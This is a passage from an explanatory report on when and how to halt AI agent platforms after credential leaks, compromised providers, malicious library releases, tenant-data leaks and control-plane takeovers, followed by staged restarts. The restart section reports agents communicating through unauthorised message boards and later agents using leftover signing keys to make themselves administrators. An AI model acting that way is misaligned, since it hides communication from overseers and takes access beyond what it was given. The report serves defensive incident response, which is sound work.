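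Salesforce kept its own service running while it responded. On August 20, Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce accounts. This cut off one application for every customer, much like disabling one tool for all 40 shops. The companies then believed that only the Salesforce connection had leaked. On August 28, after Google reported that the thieves also had tokens for other services, Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products. It reconnected them on September 7, except for Drift.

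### Four kinds of leak

The right scope depends on what the stolen credential opens.

| What leaked | What the thief can do | How to end it | Which agents have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shoe shop's key to its payment account | Pay refunds from that shop | The payment company revokes the key | The shoe shop's refund agent, until it has a new key |
| The platform's own key to the payment company, which all 40 shops use | Pay refunds from any shop | Staff replace the key and revoke the old one | At most, every shop's refund agent, for a few minutes |
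| The store that holds every shop's keys | Act as any shop on any connected service | Staff shut the thief out of the store, then the shops replace every key | All of them, if staff can't shut the thief out any other way |
| The key that signs the agents' tokens | Make new tokens for any agent | Every service rejects the old signing key | All of them, until they have tokens under a new key |

The theft of one customer's key rarely justifies stopping other customers' agents, but staff have to find out where the thief got it. If a clerk pasted it into a public document, only the shoe shop is affected. If it came from the platform's logs, the other 39 shops' keys may be there too, and staff should respond as if every key had been stolen.

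If the payment company allows two valid keys at once, staff can install a new shared key before revoking the old one. No shop loses service, but the thief keeps access until staff revoke the old key. Suppose the replacement takes 15 minutes and the thief takes $600 a minute. Installing first then costs $9,000 in thefts. Revoking first disables refunds everywhere for 15 minutes, which costs about $2,250 at the earlier example's rate of $1,000 an hour plus $2,000 to reverse. Revoking first is cheaper if the thief takes more than $150 a minute, or if staff see more than a one-in-four chance that a thief is taking $600 a minute.

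A stolen key store is harder to deal with because outside companies issued most of the keys. With five tools per shop, it may hold 200 keys, and the platform often can't revoke a key that a payment company gave to the shoe shop. At ten minutes a key, one person would need about 33 hours to replace them all, but the shops could finish in 50 minutes if each replaced its own five at the same time. So the fastest response is to warn every shop at once, provided the thief can no longer read the store.

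Revoking individual tokens does not work once a signing key is stolen, because the thief can make new tokens faster than staff can find them. Companies routinely replace signing keys in four steps.

1. Create a new signing key.
2. Tell every service that checks tokens to accept the new key as well as the old one.
3. Give every agent a token signed with the new key.
4. Tell the services to reject the old key.

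After a key is stolen, replacing it (step 4) has to come first, or the thief can keep making valid tokens during the other three steps. Every agent then fails until it has a new token, so replacing the key is itself a global stop. The stop may last only minutes if software carries out the other steps. However, a service with a saved copy of the old key will accept forged tokens until it refreshes that copy.

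If the platform also signs stop orders with the leaked key, the thief could lift the halt by signing an order to resume. Using a separate key for stop and resume orders prevents this.

### Revoking keys without halting agents

Mass revocation invalidates a whole class of credentials at once. It is enough by itself if staff have closed the thief's way in, can list every credential the thief may have copied, and have no sign that anyone has tampered with the agents. The agents then only need new keys.

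Apify, which runs programs that collect data from websites, seems to have been in roughly this position in November 2026. According to Apify's *Security incident* (2026), an intruder used a stolen credential to get into customers' accounts on November 9 and 10. The company detected this on November 11 and cut off the intruder's access. It then replaced important internal secrets, revoked some connections to outside services as a precaution, and notified affected customers individually. Apify announced no shutdown, and on November 12 it reported no further activity from the intruder since November 11.

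Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs and agents for software developers, also did not announce a shutdown. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) reports that the company blocked the attack and emailed the owners of the accounts whose stored settings the attacker had accessed.

A platform can also retire one type of credential. KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* describes how Mixpanel, which analyses how people use apps, stopped accepting an older type of secret on its export and query interfaces. Both now accept only service accounts, which are identities made for programs. Programs that still used the old secret lost access to those interfaces until someone updated them, but the rest of the product stayed available. The response didn't depend on knowing which customers the breach affected, and Mixpanel had not said how many there were.

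Revoking many tokens at once can still interrupt a lot of work. An agent fails mid-step when its token stops working, unless its program can fetch a new one. Revoking the tokens of all 40 shops at 2 p.m. could therefore leave as many half-finished sales as a global stop. If nobody is misusing the tokens yet, staff can let runs reach a safe stopping point before revoking the tokens.

The way a platform stores keys affects how many it has to revoke. Apify now keeps its customers' access tokens only as hashes, scrambled versions that let software recognise a token but not recover it. A thief who copies the hashes can't sign in with them. Hashing works for tokens that customers present to the platform, but not for the shoe shop's payment key, because the platform has to send that key to the payment company in its original form.

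### What a halt adds

Halting a platform doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already copied. Airbyte, a company that copies data between its customers' software systems, shut down its cloud service in November 2026 after credentials were stolen. But Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, warned customers that any affected credential "can still be used until it is revoked". Harm from copied keys therefore doesn't count towards the threshold for a halt.

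A halt can prevent further theft. If the thief can still read the store, they can also steal every replacement key that a shop enters. Suppose the 40 shops replace their 200 keys between 2 and 3 p.m., and the thief reads the store again at 3:30. The shops have wasted 33 hours of work and are no safer. Taking the store offline first prevents this, although it stops every agent that needs a key from it. The halt only has to last until staff have secured the store, and each shop can then resume once it has replaced its own keys.

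Halting the agents is also necessary if the thief can give them orders. A thief with access to the control plane could edit the refund agent's instructions, and the agent would then pay false refunds with a valid key. Replacing the key wouldn't help, because the agent would receive the new one.

A halt can also make a thief easier to detect. While the agents are running, a refund the thief orders with the shoe shop's key looks like any other. If the payment company records a refund while the agents are off, someone else probably has the key, unless the refund was already queued. But the shop loses service while staff watch for this, so this benefit alone is a poor reason to order a halt.

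### What companies did

Many companies that host software or connect it to other services lost credentials in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least nine incidents at AI development platforms in October, though Wiz hasn't confirmed that the same attackers were behind them all. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the hosting company Railway believes its attacker wanted keys to AI models. These companies' businesses differed somewhat from the refund platform's, but they faced the same choice between stopping everyone and replacing keys.

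The companies' own notices include GitBook's *Security incident* (2026) and Northflank's *Status Page* (2026). GitBook hosts documentation, and Northflank is also a hosting company. DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026) covers Acquia, which hosts websites. Pipedream connects AI agents and other programs to outside services. One of its customers was Perplexity, an AI company whose updates appear in IsAIDownNow's *Perplexity problems on 4 December 2026* (2026).

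| Company | Detection | Action | Scope of the stop | Customers affected | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, over Drift | By August 20, 2025, 12 days after the first known theft | Revoked Drift's tokens, then disconnected all Salesloft products | One application, later one supplier | Potentially more than 700 organisations | September 7, except for Drift |
| Railway | October 20, 2026, 13:58 UTC | Halted builds twice, then invalidated every user session and token | One function, for all customers | At most 1.85% of workspaces | Builds back on all plans by 22:49 UTC on October 22 |
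| Northflank | October 30, 11:43 UTC | Told all customers to replace every secret | No announced halt | Not disclosed | Outage still listed on November 1 |
| GitBook | November 2, "immediately" after the access at 18:00 UTC | Took its app and private pages offline and invalidated every customer's API tokens | Most of the platform | Not disclosed | 03:37 UTC on November 3, then a second outage from 05:16 to 12:32 |
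| Apify | November 11, 12:13 UTC | Cut off the intruder, replaced secrets and revoked some connections | No announced halt | Not disclosed | No shutdown to reverse |
| Airbyte | November 16, 10:36 p.m. Pacific | Revoked keys, then shut down at 4:45 a.m. | The whole cloud service | About 20%, including unconfirmed cases | Most service back on November 19 and 20 |
| Acquia | November 21 | Took its administration interface offline and replaced credentials | The control plane, with customers' websites still up | Not disclosed | Main tools back by December 2 |
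| Pipedream | December 3 | Disabled everything at 17:27 UTC on December 4 | The whole service | Not disclosed | Connectors still off at Perplexity early on December 5 |

Railway's "builds" turn customers' code into running programs, so halting them stopped customers from releasing new versions.

Each company either halted its platform or kept it running, so none of these cases shows what would have happened if it had done the opposite. Apify kept running and reported no further intrusion, but it faced a different attack from Airbyte's, and a shutdown might have prevented a lot of harm or none.

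### Airbyte's shutdown and the 20%

Airbyte's figure of about 20% includes both cloud customers whose credentials the company confirmed the intruder had read and those for whom it couldn't rule this out. Tricot doesn't say how large each group was, so the share of confirmed thefts could be much smaller.

Airbyte stopped four other customers for every one at risk, but the shutdown may be the reason that other 80% were safe. It may also have made no difference, because staff had spent the previous six hours revoking keys and closing systems, which may already have ended the thefts.

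The decision has to be judged on what staff knew at 4:45 a.m. on November 17. They knew they had an intruder, and they had already shut down the systems they knew or suspected the intruder had reached. The report on what the intruder had accessed didn't arrive until 10:13 that morning. Because staff couldn't tell which customers were exposed, a full shutdown was a reasonable choice, even though it kept most customers offline for about 67 hours. It is harder to judge whether they should have done it earlier. The full shutdown came more than ten hours after the intruder first accessed customers' credentials, but Tricot doesn't say when the intruder read the last of them.

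The stop also left the intruder able to publish Airbyte's software. On November 25, the intruder uploaded altered copies to a public library of software packages. For a few hours, these copies could send users' credentials to an outside server. Airbyte paused its cloud customers' data transfers for about five hours. That couldn't protect people who had installed the altered software on their own computers, so Airbyte also replaced the packages and published a warning. A list of credentials to revoke therefore has to include the ones that let staff publish software, even if no agent ever uses them.

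By December 3, Airbyte was still restoring some connections, and the interface that AI agents use to access its service was still offline for security tests.

### How soon customers could act

GitBook halted its platform quickly but was slow to advise customers. The attacker gained access at 18:00 UTC on November 2. GitBook first reported trouble on its status page at 20:26, describing it as a sign-in problem (APIStatus.watch, *GitBook outage on Nov 2, 2026*, 2026). At 12:15 the next day, it disclosed the intrusion and told customers they didn't need to do anything yet (APIStatus.watch, *GitBook outage on Nov 3, 2026*, 2026). About three hours later, it told them to replace any keys connecting GitBook to other tools. By then the attacker might have had those keys for about 21 hours.

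GitBook had good reason to take its app offline, because someone had obtained credentials to its infrastructure and it couldn't yet be sure its systems were secure. It could also invalidate the tokens it had issued, but not keys from other companies, so warning customers was as important as halting the platform.

Northflank gave that warning less than two hours after its first alert. At 13:40 UTC on October 30, it told customers to replace their environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep keys. Eighteen minutes later, it told them to assume that attackers had decrypted all of those variables. Northflank hadn't established how many customers were affected, but it had already changed its network rules several times to block the attack, which made replacement keys less likely to leak too. Some customers soon confirmed that strangers had used their AI keys, which halting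 the customers' programs wouldn't have prevented.

It isn't clear how much of Northflank's service was down. Its status page showed a major outage for seven components, including the services and jobs that run customers' programs, but the updates don't mention a deliberate halt. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that the page showed a major outage until 1 a.m. German time on October 31, but Bot Mutiny found the seven still marked that way on November 1. The markings may have reflected the seriousness of the incident more than the state of the service.

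A false warning costs much less than a halt. If each of the refund platform's 40 shops spent 50 minutes replacing keys, at $60 an hour, the total would be about $2,000. Wiz investigated two thefts of business credentials in which strangers ran up a total of about $100,000 in charges for AI models. At an average of $50,000 per theft, a 4% chance of one such theft would justify the warning. The shops would learn to ignore warnings if too many were false, so each one should identify which keys are at risk and why.

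Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026) adds two instructions that such a warning should include. Customers should permanently delete old credentials instead of disabling them, since someone could switch a disabled key back on. They should also check each outside service's access logs from November 19, two days before Acquia detected the intrusion.

### Pipedream's delay and Railway's second halt

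Pipedream learned of its incident on December 3 and disabled its service at 17:27 UTC the next day, at least 17 hours later. It held keys to other companies' services on behalf of its customers' users, so a theft there resembled the loss of the refund platform's whole store. What Pipedream knew on December 3 is not public. It waited too long if it knew that someone could read those keys, but a day's investigation before cutting off every customer is easier to defend if it knew only of a suspicious sign-in.

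According to Perplexity's updates, the attackers had obtained some of its customers' keys to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Those keys could have worked without Pipedream, so shutting down the platform could not ensure that they were unusable. Perplexity kept its Slack connection off while it worked with Slack, and by 02:04 UTC on December 5 it had contacted every customer with affected credentials. Its website and apps ran throughout. IsAIDownNow marked the incident as resolved on December 8, after everything had looked normal for 15 minutes, but this doesn't establish when Pipedream itself returned.

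Railway's first halt was too narrow and too short, although this was hard to see at the time. Railway stopped builds at 17:03 UTC on October 20 and replaced the stolen credential 25 minutes later. Staff checked their work, believed they had contained the attack and allowed builds again. They did not know that the attacker also had a copy of Railway's internal code, which made it much easier to find other ways in. The attacker came back, and Railway halted builds again at 07:22 the next morning.

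The attacker was out by 09:24. Railway then waited almost 11 hours before invalidating every user's session and token, even though at most 1.85% of workspaces had lost data. Railway could hardly have used that figure to choose a narrower response, since it comes from the investigation that followed. But staff could have asked on the first evening whether the attacker had used the stolen credential to copy anything that would remain usable after the credential stopped working.

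### What to leave running

A platform can keep some services running when it halts after a leak. GitBook kept public pages online "for as long as possible" from cached copies, which readers could load without signing in. Airbyte's cloud shutdown didn't affect customers of its Flex product, because their data moved through separate systems on their own infrastructure. The refund platform could keep a page online with each shop's returns policy and telephone number, even with every agent off.

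Acquia took its control plane offline while staff replaced credentials but left its customers' websites running, so visitors lost nothing. This works less well for agents, because an agent that nobody can reconfigure for a week keeps making payments, whereas a website usually keeps showing the same pages. If the refund platform closed its console because an intruder had an administrator's key, it would need another way to stop the agents, such as a command sent directly to the tool gateway.

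Closing the control plane can also delay the replacement of keys, because customers usually enter new keys there. Northflank kept its app and API working on October 30, and that afternoon it gave all users a way to change the passwords of two common types of database. By contrast, Acquia customers who reconnected one of its deployment tools between November 25 and 27, following its first instructions, later had to repeat the steps.

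## Halting the platform when a provider or shared component fails

New keys don't help if malicious software on the agents' servers can copy them. A fault in anything every agent uses can affect all 40 shops at once, but the operator can often stop the shared part and leave the rest running.

| What has failed | Evidence | Narrowest stop that works | When that stop is global in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
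| A model provider, because of an intruder | A notice from the provider, or odd output from agents on its models only | Block all traffic to that provider | No agent can use another provider |
| A shared software library | The bad version on a server | Isolate the servers that have it and replace every key they could read | Every server has it, or one infected server could read every shop's keys |
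| A model version or shared instruction | Errors that begin with the change and vanish on the old version | Block that version | Every agent uses it and no earlier version is available |
| The separation between tenants | One shop's data in another shop's results | Disable the component that mixes the data, for every tenant | All agents get their data through that component |
| The control plane | Changes that nobody ordered, or "stopped" agents that still act | Cut the agents off by a route outside the control plane | Almost always |

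### A compromised model provider

An intruder inside a model provider could read the messages the platform sends and change the replies. An altered reply could name the refund tool and an order number, and the platform would pay the refund if its rules allowed it.

An outage is easy to notice because calls fail, but altered replies may look normal. If another company's cloud offers the same model, staff can send saved cases through both services and compare the answers. That test would miss an intruder who altered replies to only one shop, so operators will usually depend on the provider to tell them about tampering. Companies that host models do get breached, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a breach at Hugging Face.

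If the provider supplies only text, blocking its traffic at the model gateway is enough. Agents that can use another provider keep running, so a full halt is unnecessary. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents in their index let customers choose between providers. HubSpot Breeze supported only OpenAI's models, so blocking OpenAI would have stopped every Breeze agent.

Nearly all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault at one provider could affect many operators, who might all try to move to the other two at the same time. The refund platform should find out beforehand how much traffic its backup account allows. If the 40 shops together make 1,200 calls a minute and the backup allows 300, only ten shops can move.

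#### Providers that hold keys or run tools

Some model providers also connect agents to outside services. In October 2025, a fault affected Anthropic's connectors and the tools it runs on its own servers (*Elevated errors using Claude.ai connectors, API server tools, and API MCP Connectors*, 2025). After a similar fault, OpenAI told a small fraction of users to reconnect their apps by hand. Neither company described an intrusion, but an intruder at such a provider might be able to use its connections.

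If the shops have connected their payment accounts through the model provider, blocking the platform's traffic to the provider would leave those connections open, and an intruder could still pay refunds. The payment company has to revoke the access it gave the provider. This stops refunds at every shop that connected this way, while agents on another model can still answer messages.

A backup also has to be independent of the service that failed. Asana (2025) reported that the Cloudflare outage of November 18 disrupted its AI connection server for three hours because the server relied on Cloudflare for storage. About 100 users received errors or couldn't reach the server. Switching models wouldn't have helped their agents, because the fault was in the tool.

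#### Switching models mid-task

A program that switches models mid-run usually sends the new model the whole conversation, including everything the old model wrote. If an intruder had added "this customer's returns need no checks" to an earlier reply, the new model might act on it.

A replacement model may repeat a charge that is still on its way to the payment company. It may also need tool calls in a different format from the original model. And if it costs twice as much, a run that used to cost $0.60 will reach its $1 limit before it finishes.

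Using the replacement only for new runs is safer. Runs in progress can wait at a safe stopping point, and staff can later restart them from the order and payment records instead of the old conversation. Each shop must also have agreed to let a second company process its customers' messages. If only 25 shops have agreed, the other 15 have to stop.

### A malicious library release: LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway software with the budget checks described earlier, is also a library (a package of code) that other programs include to connect to AI models. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing versions of it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

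Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. LiteLLM hadn't specified a version of Trivy, so the process used a compromised one. All steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived keys for publishing releases, and the attackers took those keys. Trend Micro notes that the real scan still ran afterwards and produced normal output, so LiteLLM's staff had no visible sign of trouble.

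An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malware by accident. The times below come from the engineer's record, *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (FutureSearch, 2026), and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor downloads 1.82.8, because one of its plugins needs LiteLLM |
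| 11:09 | The engineer restarts the laptop, which 11,000 copies of a process have overwhelmed |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malware with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent |
| 11:58 | The engineer downloads a fresh copy from PyPI, finds the same file and reports it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |

Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably right, because the engineer could still download the malware 79 minutes after the first upload, when PyPI received its first report. An operator who checked only the first 46 minutes could miss infected servers. The download counts may exceed the number of victims, because one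 automated system can download a package many times.

#### Finding the right scope

Claude Code first told the engineer that an agent had got stuck in a loop. An operator who believed this might have stopped that agent and left the library in place. This would have achieved little, because version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever any Python program started. The engineer later reopened the editor, which loaded the malicious package again.

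The stop therefore has to cover the library version. Suppose the refund platform runs on 20 servers, and that morning its software set up four of them with the newest version of LiteLLM.

1. Staff block new installations, so that no more servers pick up the bad version.
2. They search all 20 servers, and their stored copies of packages, for 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.
3. They disconnect the four infected servers and move that work to the other 16.
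4. They replace every key that the four servers could read.

Most shops notice nothing if each server holds only its own shops' keys. If every server holds all 200 keys, the fourth step affects all 40 shops, even though 16 servers are clean.

One infected server can also put the others at risk. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware looked for access to Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. If it found access, it read the group's stored secrets and tried to install itself on every server. If the four servers had such access, staff should make the stop global by isolating all 20 until they have checked them.

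#### What kept operators safe

LiteLLM reported that its cloud service and its official ready-made gateway package, which used fixed library versions, were unaffected. LangWatch (2026), which makes tools for testing agents, also kept the bad release out by using fixed versions. The AI agent company Dropzone AI checked its systems the same day, found no trace of the bad versions and began replacing sensitive credentials as a precaution. It reported no impact on its service (Dropzone AI's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026)). None of these companies had a reason to halt its customers' agents.

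FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), Meta then paused its work with Mercor, a stop limited to one supplier.

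PyPI recommends a waiting period, such as three days, before installing any new release. This wait would have kept out both versions, but it can delay urgent security fixes unless staff make exceptions.

PyPI protected everyone else by quarantining LiteLLM. LiteLLM's own channels were unreliable that day because the owner's account closed a public warning about the malware as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. The quarantine covered the whole package, as Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* (2026) notes, so the safe versions were unavailable from PyPI too. It had ended by 20:15 UTC, but an operator rebuilding a server while it lasted would have needed its own copy of a safe version.

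LiteLLM paused new releases until March 30 and rebuilt its release process with isolated steps and signatures on its ready-made packages. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that these changes didn't prevent a second incident. On October 21, LiteLLM's own process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The false releases in March had lacked an entry in LiteLLM's public code repository, which was a clue that they were false. A valid signature shows that a release came from the expected process, but not that the process was free of intruders. Operators therefore still need to be able to block a library version after installing it.

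### A faulty model version or shared instruction

A model update or an edited instruction can make every agent worse without any intruder. The best evidence comes from comparing the old and new versions. Suppose wrong refunds rise from 1% to 5% after a model update. Staff can run saved cases on both versions with the refund tool off. Twenty cases are too few, because the new version would have a 36% chance of making no mistakes. With 100 cases, that chance falls below 1%.

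The narrowest stop blocks the faulty version and leaves agents on other versions running. The Knight Capital case showed that an update isn't always the cause, so staff should turn off the refund tool before they go back to the old version.

Blocking a version is a global stop if every agent uses it and no earlier version is available. A provider may have retired the earlier version, or may withdraw the current one without warning, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The platform can usually restore an earlier version of a shared instruction itself if it has kept the text.

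Some platforms request the "latest" version of a model instead of a specific one. Their staff may not know when the model changed, and they can't restore the previous version because they never recorded which one it was. Naming a version also lets staff try an update at two shops before the other 38 receive it, although a fault that affects only unusual orders may not show up at those two.

### Failed separation between tenants: Asana

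If the shoe shop's agent can read the bookshop's orders, stopping it protects the bookshop only from that agent. Other shops' agents may be able to read the orders too, so the operator has to stop the component that fails to keep the shops' data separate.

Asana, which makes project management software, faced this choice in June 2025. On May 1 it had released a server that let AI programs read and change customers' projects and tasks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to outside data and tools. On June 4, Asana found a flaw that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users. UpGuard (2025) reports that the flaw seems to have been there since the release, and that users could have seen only the kinds of information their own permissions covered.

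Asana took the server offline for every customer. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* (2025) reports that roughly 1,000 of more than 130,000 customers were affected. Asana also lets an administrator block the server for a single customer, but that would have done little. Among 1,000 customers, there are 999,000 ways for one to read another's data, and blocking one customer's requests removes only 999 of them.

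Asana's stop covered its MCP server and left the main product running. Its status entries, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), list only that server as unavailable, from June 5 to June 17. Most customers lost nothing, and those who had opted in to the server could still use Asana directly. Programs could potentially still use Asana's ordinary API too. In *API Access Revoked*, an undated forum thread, Ngoroth describes an agent that lost its MCP connection while a personal access token still worked. API access is useful if the flaw affects only the MCP server, but an operator who wanted to stop the agents altogether would have to block both the API and the MCP server.

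Disabling the server was reasonable. The feature was new and optional, so the stop disrupted little, while a leak of company plans could have done serious, irreversible harm. Asana said the flaw didn't result from a hack, and Lyons (2025), writing in The Register, found no indication that anyone had exploited it or seen another organisation's data.

Asana was slower to warn customers. Its status page described the outage as maintenance until June 16, when it notified potentially affected customers. It then asked them to look for and delete any information that belonged to other organisations. Taking the server offline couldn't remove data that an AI program had already copied into a report or a chat, so Asana should have warned customers much closer to June 4.

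SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. This prevented an agent from resuming before its owner knew about the flaw.

The same kind of stop would be much wider on the refund platform if the flaw were in the database that holds every shop's orders. Without the database, the agents couldn't look up orders or check refunds, so nearly all their work would stop. If the flaw were only in a shared memory of past conversations, staff could turn off that memory and let the agents work from the order records.

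Staff can look for such flaws by putting an invented order in one test shop and searching for it from another. Finding the order proves that separation has failed, but an empty result doesn't prove that separation works, because another tool or a saved copy of the data may still leak.

### A compromised control plane

Every scoped stop described so far relies on software to identify which agents belong to which shop, send the order to the right place and report the result. An intruder who has taken over the control plane can interfere with each step.

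| What the operator does | What an intruder could change |
|---|---|
| Chooses the shoe shop's refund agent | The list of agents, so that the order stops a different one |
| Sends the stop | The message, so that it never arrives |
| Checks the console | The display, so that it shows "stopped" while refunds continue |
| Leaves the stop in place | The stop itself, by lifting it a minute later |
| Revokes the agent's credential | The next credential, by issuing one to a new agent |

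A global stop sent from the same console as a scoped stop can fail in the same ways, so the operator needs a separate route for sending it.

Some of the evidence has to come from outside the control plane. If the console shows that every refund agent stopped at 2:05 p.m. but the payment company receives new refund requests at 2:10, something is wrong. The cause could be a queue, a copied key or a gateway that never received the stop order, so one failed stop doesn't prove there is an intruder. The case for an intruder is much stronger if staff also find unexplained new administrator accounts or edits to instructions.

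If one stop fails, the engineer can still ask the payment company to refuse only that shop's refunds. Once the evidence points to an intruder in the control plane, a narrow stop is not enough, because the intruder could use the other 39 shops' agents. Testing each scoped stop in turn would waste time.

A separate means of halting could work as follows.

1. The incident lead uses a clean computer to sign in to the company that hosts the platform's servers. The account and its hardware key have no connection to the control plane.
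2. The lead applies a network rule that blocks all traffic from the agents' servers except records going to a protected log.
3. Staff ask the payment company and other outside services to refuse requests made with the platform's and the shops' keys, in case the intruder has copied them.
4. Someone checks the payment company's own records to confirm that refunds have stopped.

The network rule is global so that it doesn't depend on the platform's records of which agent belongs to which shop, since the intruder may have changed them. It also cuts off healthy agents mid-task, so staff will have to repair half-finished sales. The control plane must not have permission to change the rule, or the intruder could remove it.

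The platform could make this stop narrower by dividing the shops into four groups of ten, each with its own control plane, servers and keys. An intruder in one group would then reach ten shops instead of 40, and the other 30 could stay online. The platform would have to maintain four copies of everything, though. Dividing the shops would also give little protection if all four groups install the same software updates automatically, since a malicious release like LiteLLM's could reach every group on the same day.

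The account for this separate route should be able to block traffic but not read customers' data, change agents or issue credentials. Anyone who stole the account could still cause an outage but couldn't use it to pay a refund.

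## Restarting agents and rehearsing stops

Once a halt has worked, someone has to decide when the 40 shops' agents may pay refunds again. Of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed, none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Perez points out that access to Fable 5 came back in stages that depended on evidence, an approach almost entirely missing from rules on stopping AI.

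### The restart in order

The refund platform could restart in eight steps. Different people can work on steps 2 to 4 at the same time, but all three should be complete before any agent runs.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the cause is gone | The fault appears in a test on the old version and not on the corrected one | An engineer who didn't write the fix |
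| 2. Replace credentials | Every outside service refuses the old key and accepts the new one | On-call engineer, and each shop's administrator for the shop's own keys |
| 3. Reconcile half-finished work | Every charge matches one order, or a named person is dealing with it | Each shop's administrator |
| 4. Review the queue | Every task has a mark: release, discard or hold | Each shop's administrator |
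| 5. Restart read-only | Agents propose correct refunds, and the tool gateway lets no payments or emails through | On-call engineer |
| 6. Restore two shops | Steps 1 to 5 are complete, and both shops agree | Incident lead |
| 7. Watch set measures | Wrong refunds, duplicate payments, errors and queue length stay within limits | On-call engineer |
| 8. Widen to eight shops, then all 40 | The measures stay within limits at each size | Incident lead |

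Restarting should require more evidence than stopping, because a mistaken restart brings back the harm and then requires a second halt. In the earlier example, a 4% chance of a wider fault that would lose $300,000 an hour justified halting 37 shops. Suppose another hour of checking would settle whether the fault remains, and waiting that hour costs $8,000. If the fault remains, restarting now would cost $300,000 in that hour, plus $20,000 for the second halt. Restarting now is therefore cheaper only if the chance that the fault remains is below 2.5%.

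Operators can accept weaker evidence of safety when restarting agents that prevent harm. For example, if fraud-checking agents can't make payments or send anything themselves, keeping them off may be riskier than letting them run.

### Confirming that the cause is gone

Arthur advises reproducing the failure before fixing it, then testing the fix on saved cases. If staff never reproduced the failure, a passed test is weak evidence that the fix worked.

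OpenAI's restart in July 2026 shows that a repair can leave the cause of a problem in place. Staff rebuilt the software service that agents were using as a message board, and OpenAI resumed tests on July 7, but agents had built a new board by the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another team had seen an agent using the first board in late May, about six weeks before the restart.

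The agents were part of the cause. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the second board had been in training while the first was in use. The company later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the agents' model. Rebuilding the service couldn't change what the model had learned. An engineer who approves step 1 should therefore ask what else helped cause the incident, and ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar.

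Old credentials can survive too. On July 19, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators. For step 2, staff should try the old key at each service and confirm that it is rejected, because deleting the known copies may leave others behind.

OpenAI later restarted workloads one at a time, with restrictions on each, and didn't automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests. It also plans to specify who may approve a restart.

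### Half-finished and queued work

Staff can find the sales that a halt interrupted by comparing charges with orders, once no delayed request can still arrive.

Reconciliation is easier if the program records each action before attempting it, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends. If staff find an entry that reads "about to refund $60 for order 8812" with no result after it, they know which payment to check. If the program writes the entry only after the action, a stop can leave a payment with no record.

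Some frameworks can repeat actions when they resume an interrupted run. Khan found that LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. If the refund agent emailed a $20 voucher and then waited for a manager's approval, the customer would get two vouchers. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Temporal didn't repeat completed work. On a framework that repeats steps, staff can close the old runs and start new ones from the order and payment records.

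The queue needs a separate review because its tasks may be out of date or contaminated. If a clerk issued a refund during the halt, staff should delete the queued task for that refund. If a task relied on the faulty order-reading tool, staff should recheck the order. Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues tested, can do much of this sorting by tracing a faulty output to every task it reached. It treats every input available to an agent as used unless the agent declares which ones it used, so it also flags some uncontaminated tasks. Staff should therefore hold flagged tasks and discard them only after a check.

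### Bringing the shops back

In the read-only step, agents look up orders and decide on refunds, but the tool gateway blocks payments and emails. Staff can compare 100 proposed refunds with their own decisions. This tests the agents' judgement, but testing the payment path requires a real refund.

Staff should restart the agents at two shops first, one that had the fault and one that didn't. In the cost example, a mistake at two of the 37 shops would lose about $16,000 an hour instead of $300,000, and staff can use the result to judge the risk at the other 35. Airbyte also restored its service in parts after its November shutdown.

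The watch should last for a set number of refunds as well as a set time, because an hour without errors is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault makes 5% of refunds wrong, 60 refunds have about a 5% chance of containing no error. The two shops together process 20 refunds an hour, so reaching 60 takes three hours. Staff should set the limit for each measure before the restart, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a bad figure. If a measure crosses its limit, the on-call engineer should stop both shops immediately, without asking for approval.

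### Restart overload

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, which did not involve AI agents, shows how restarting can prolong an incident after the fix has worked. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

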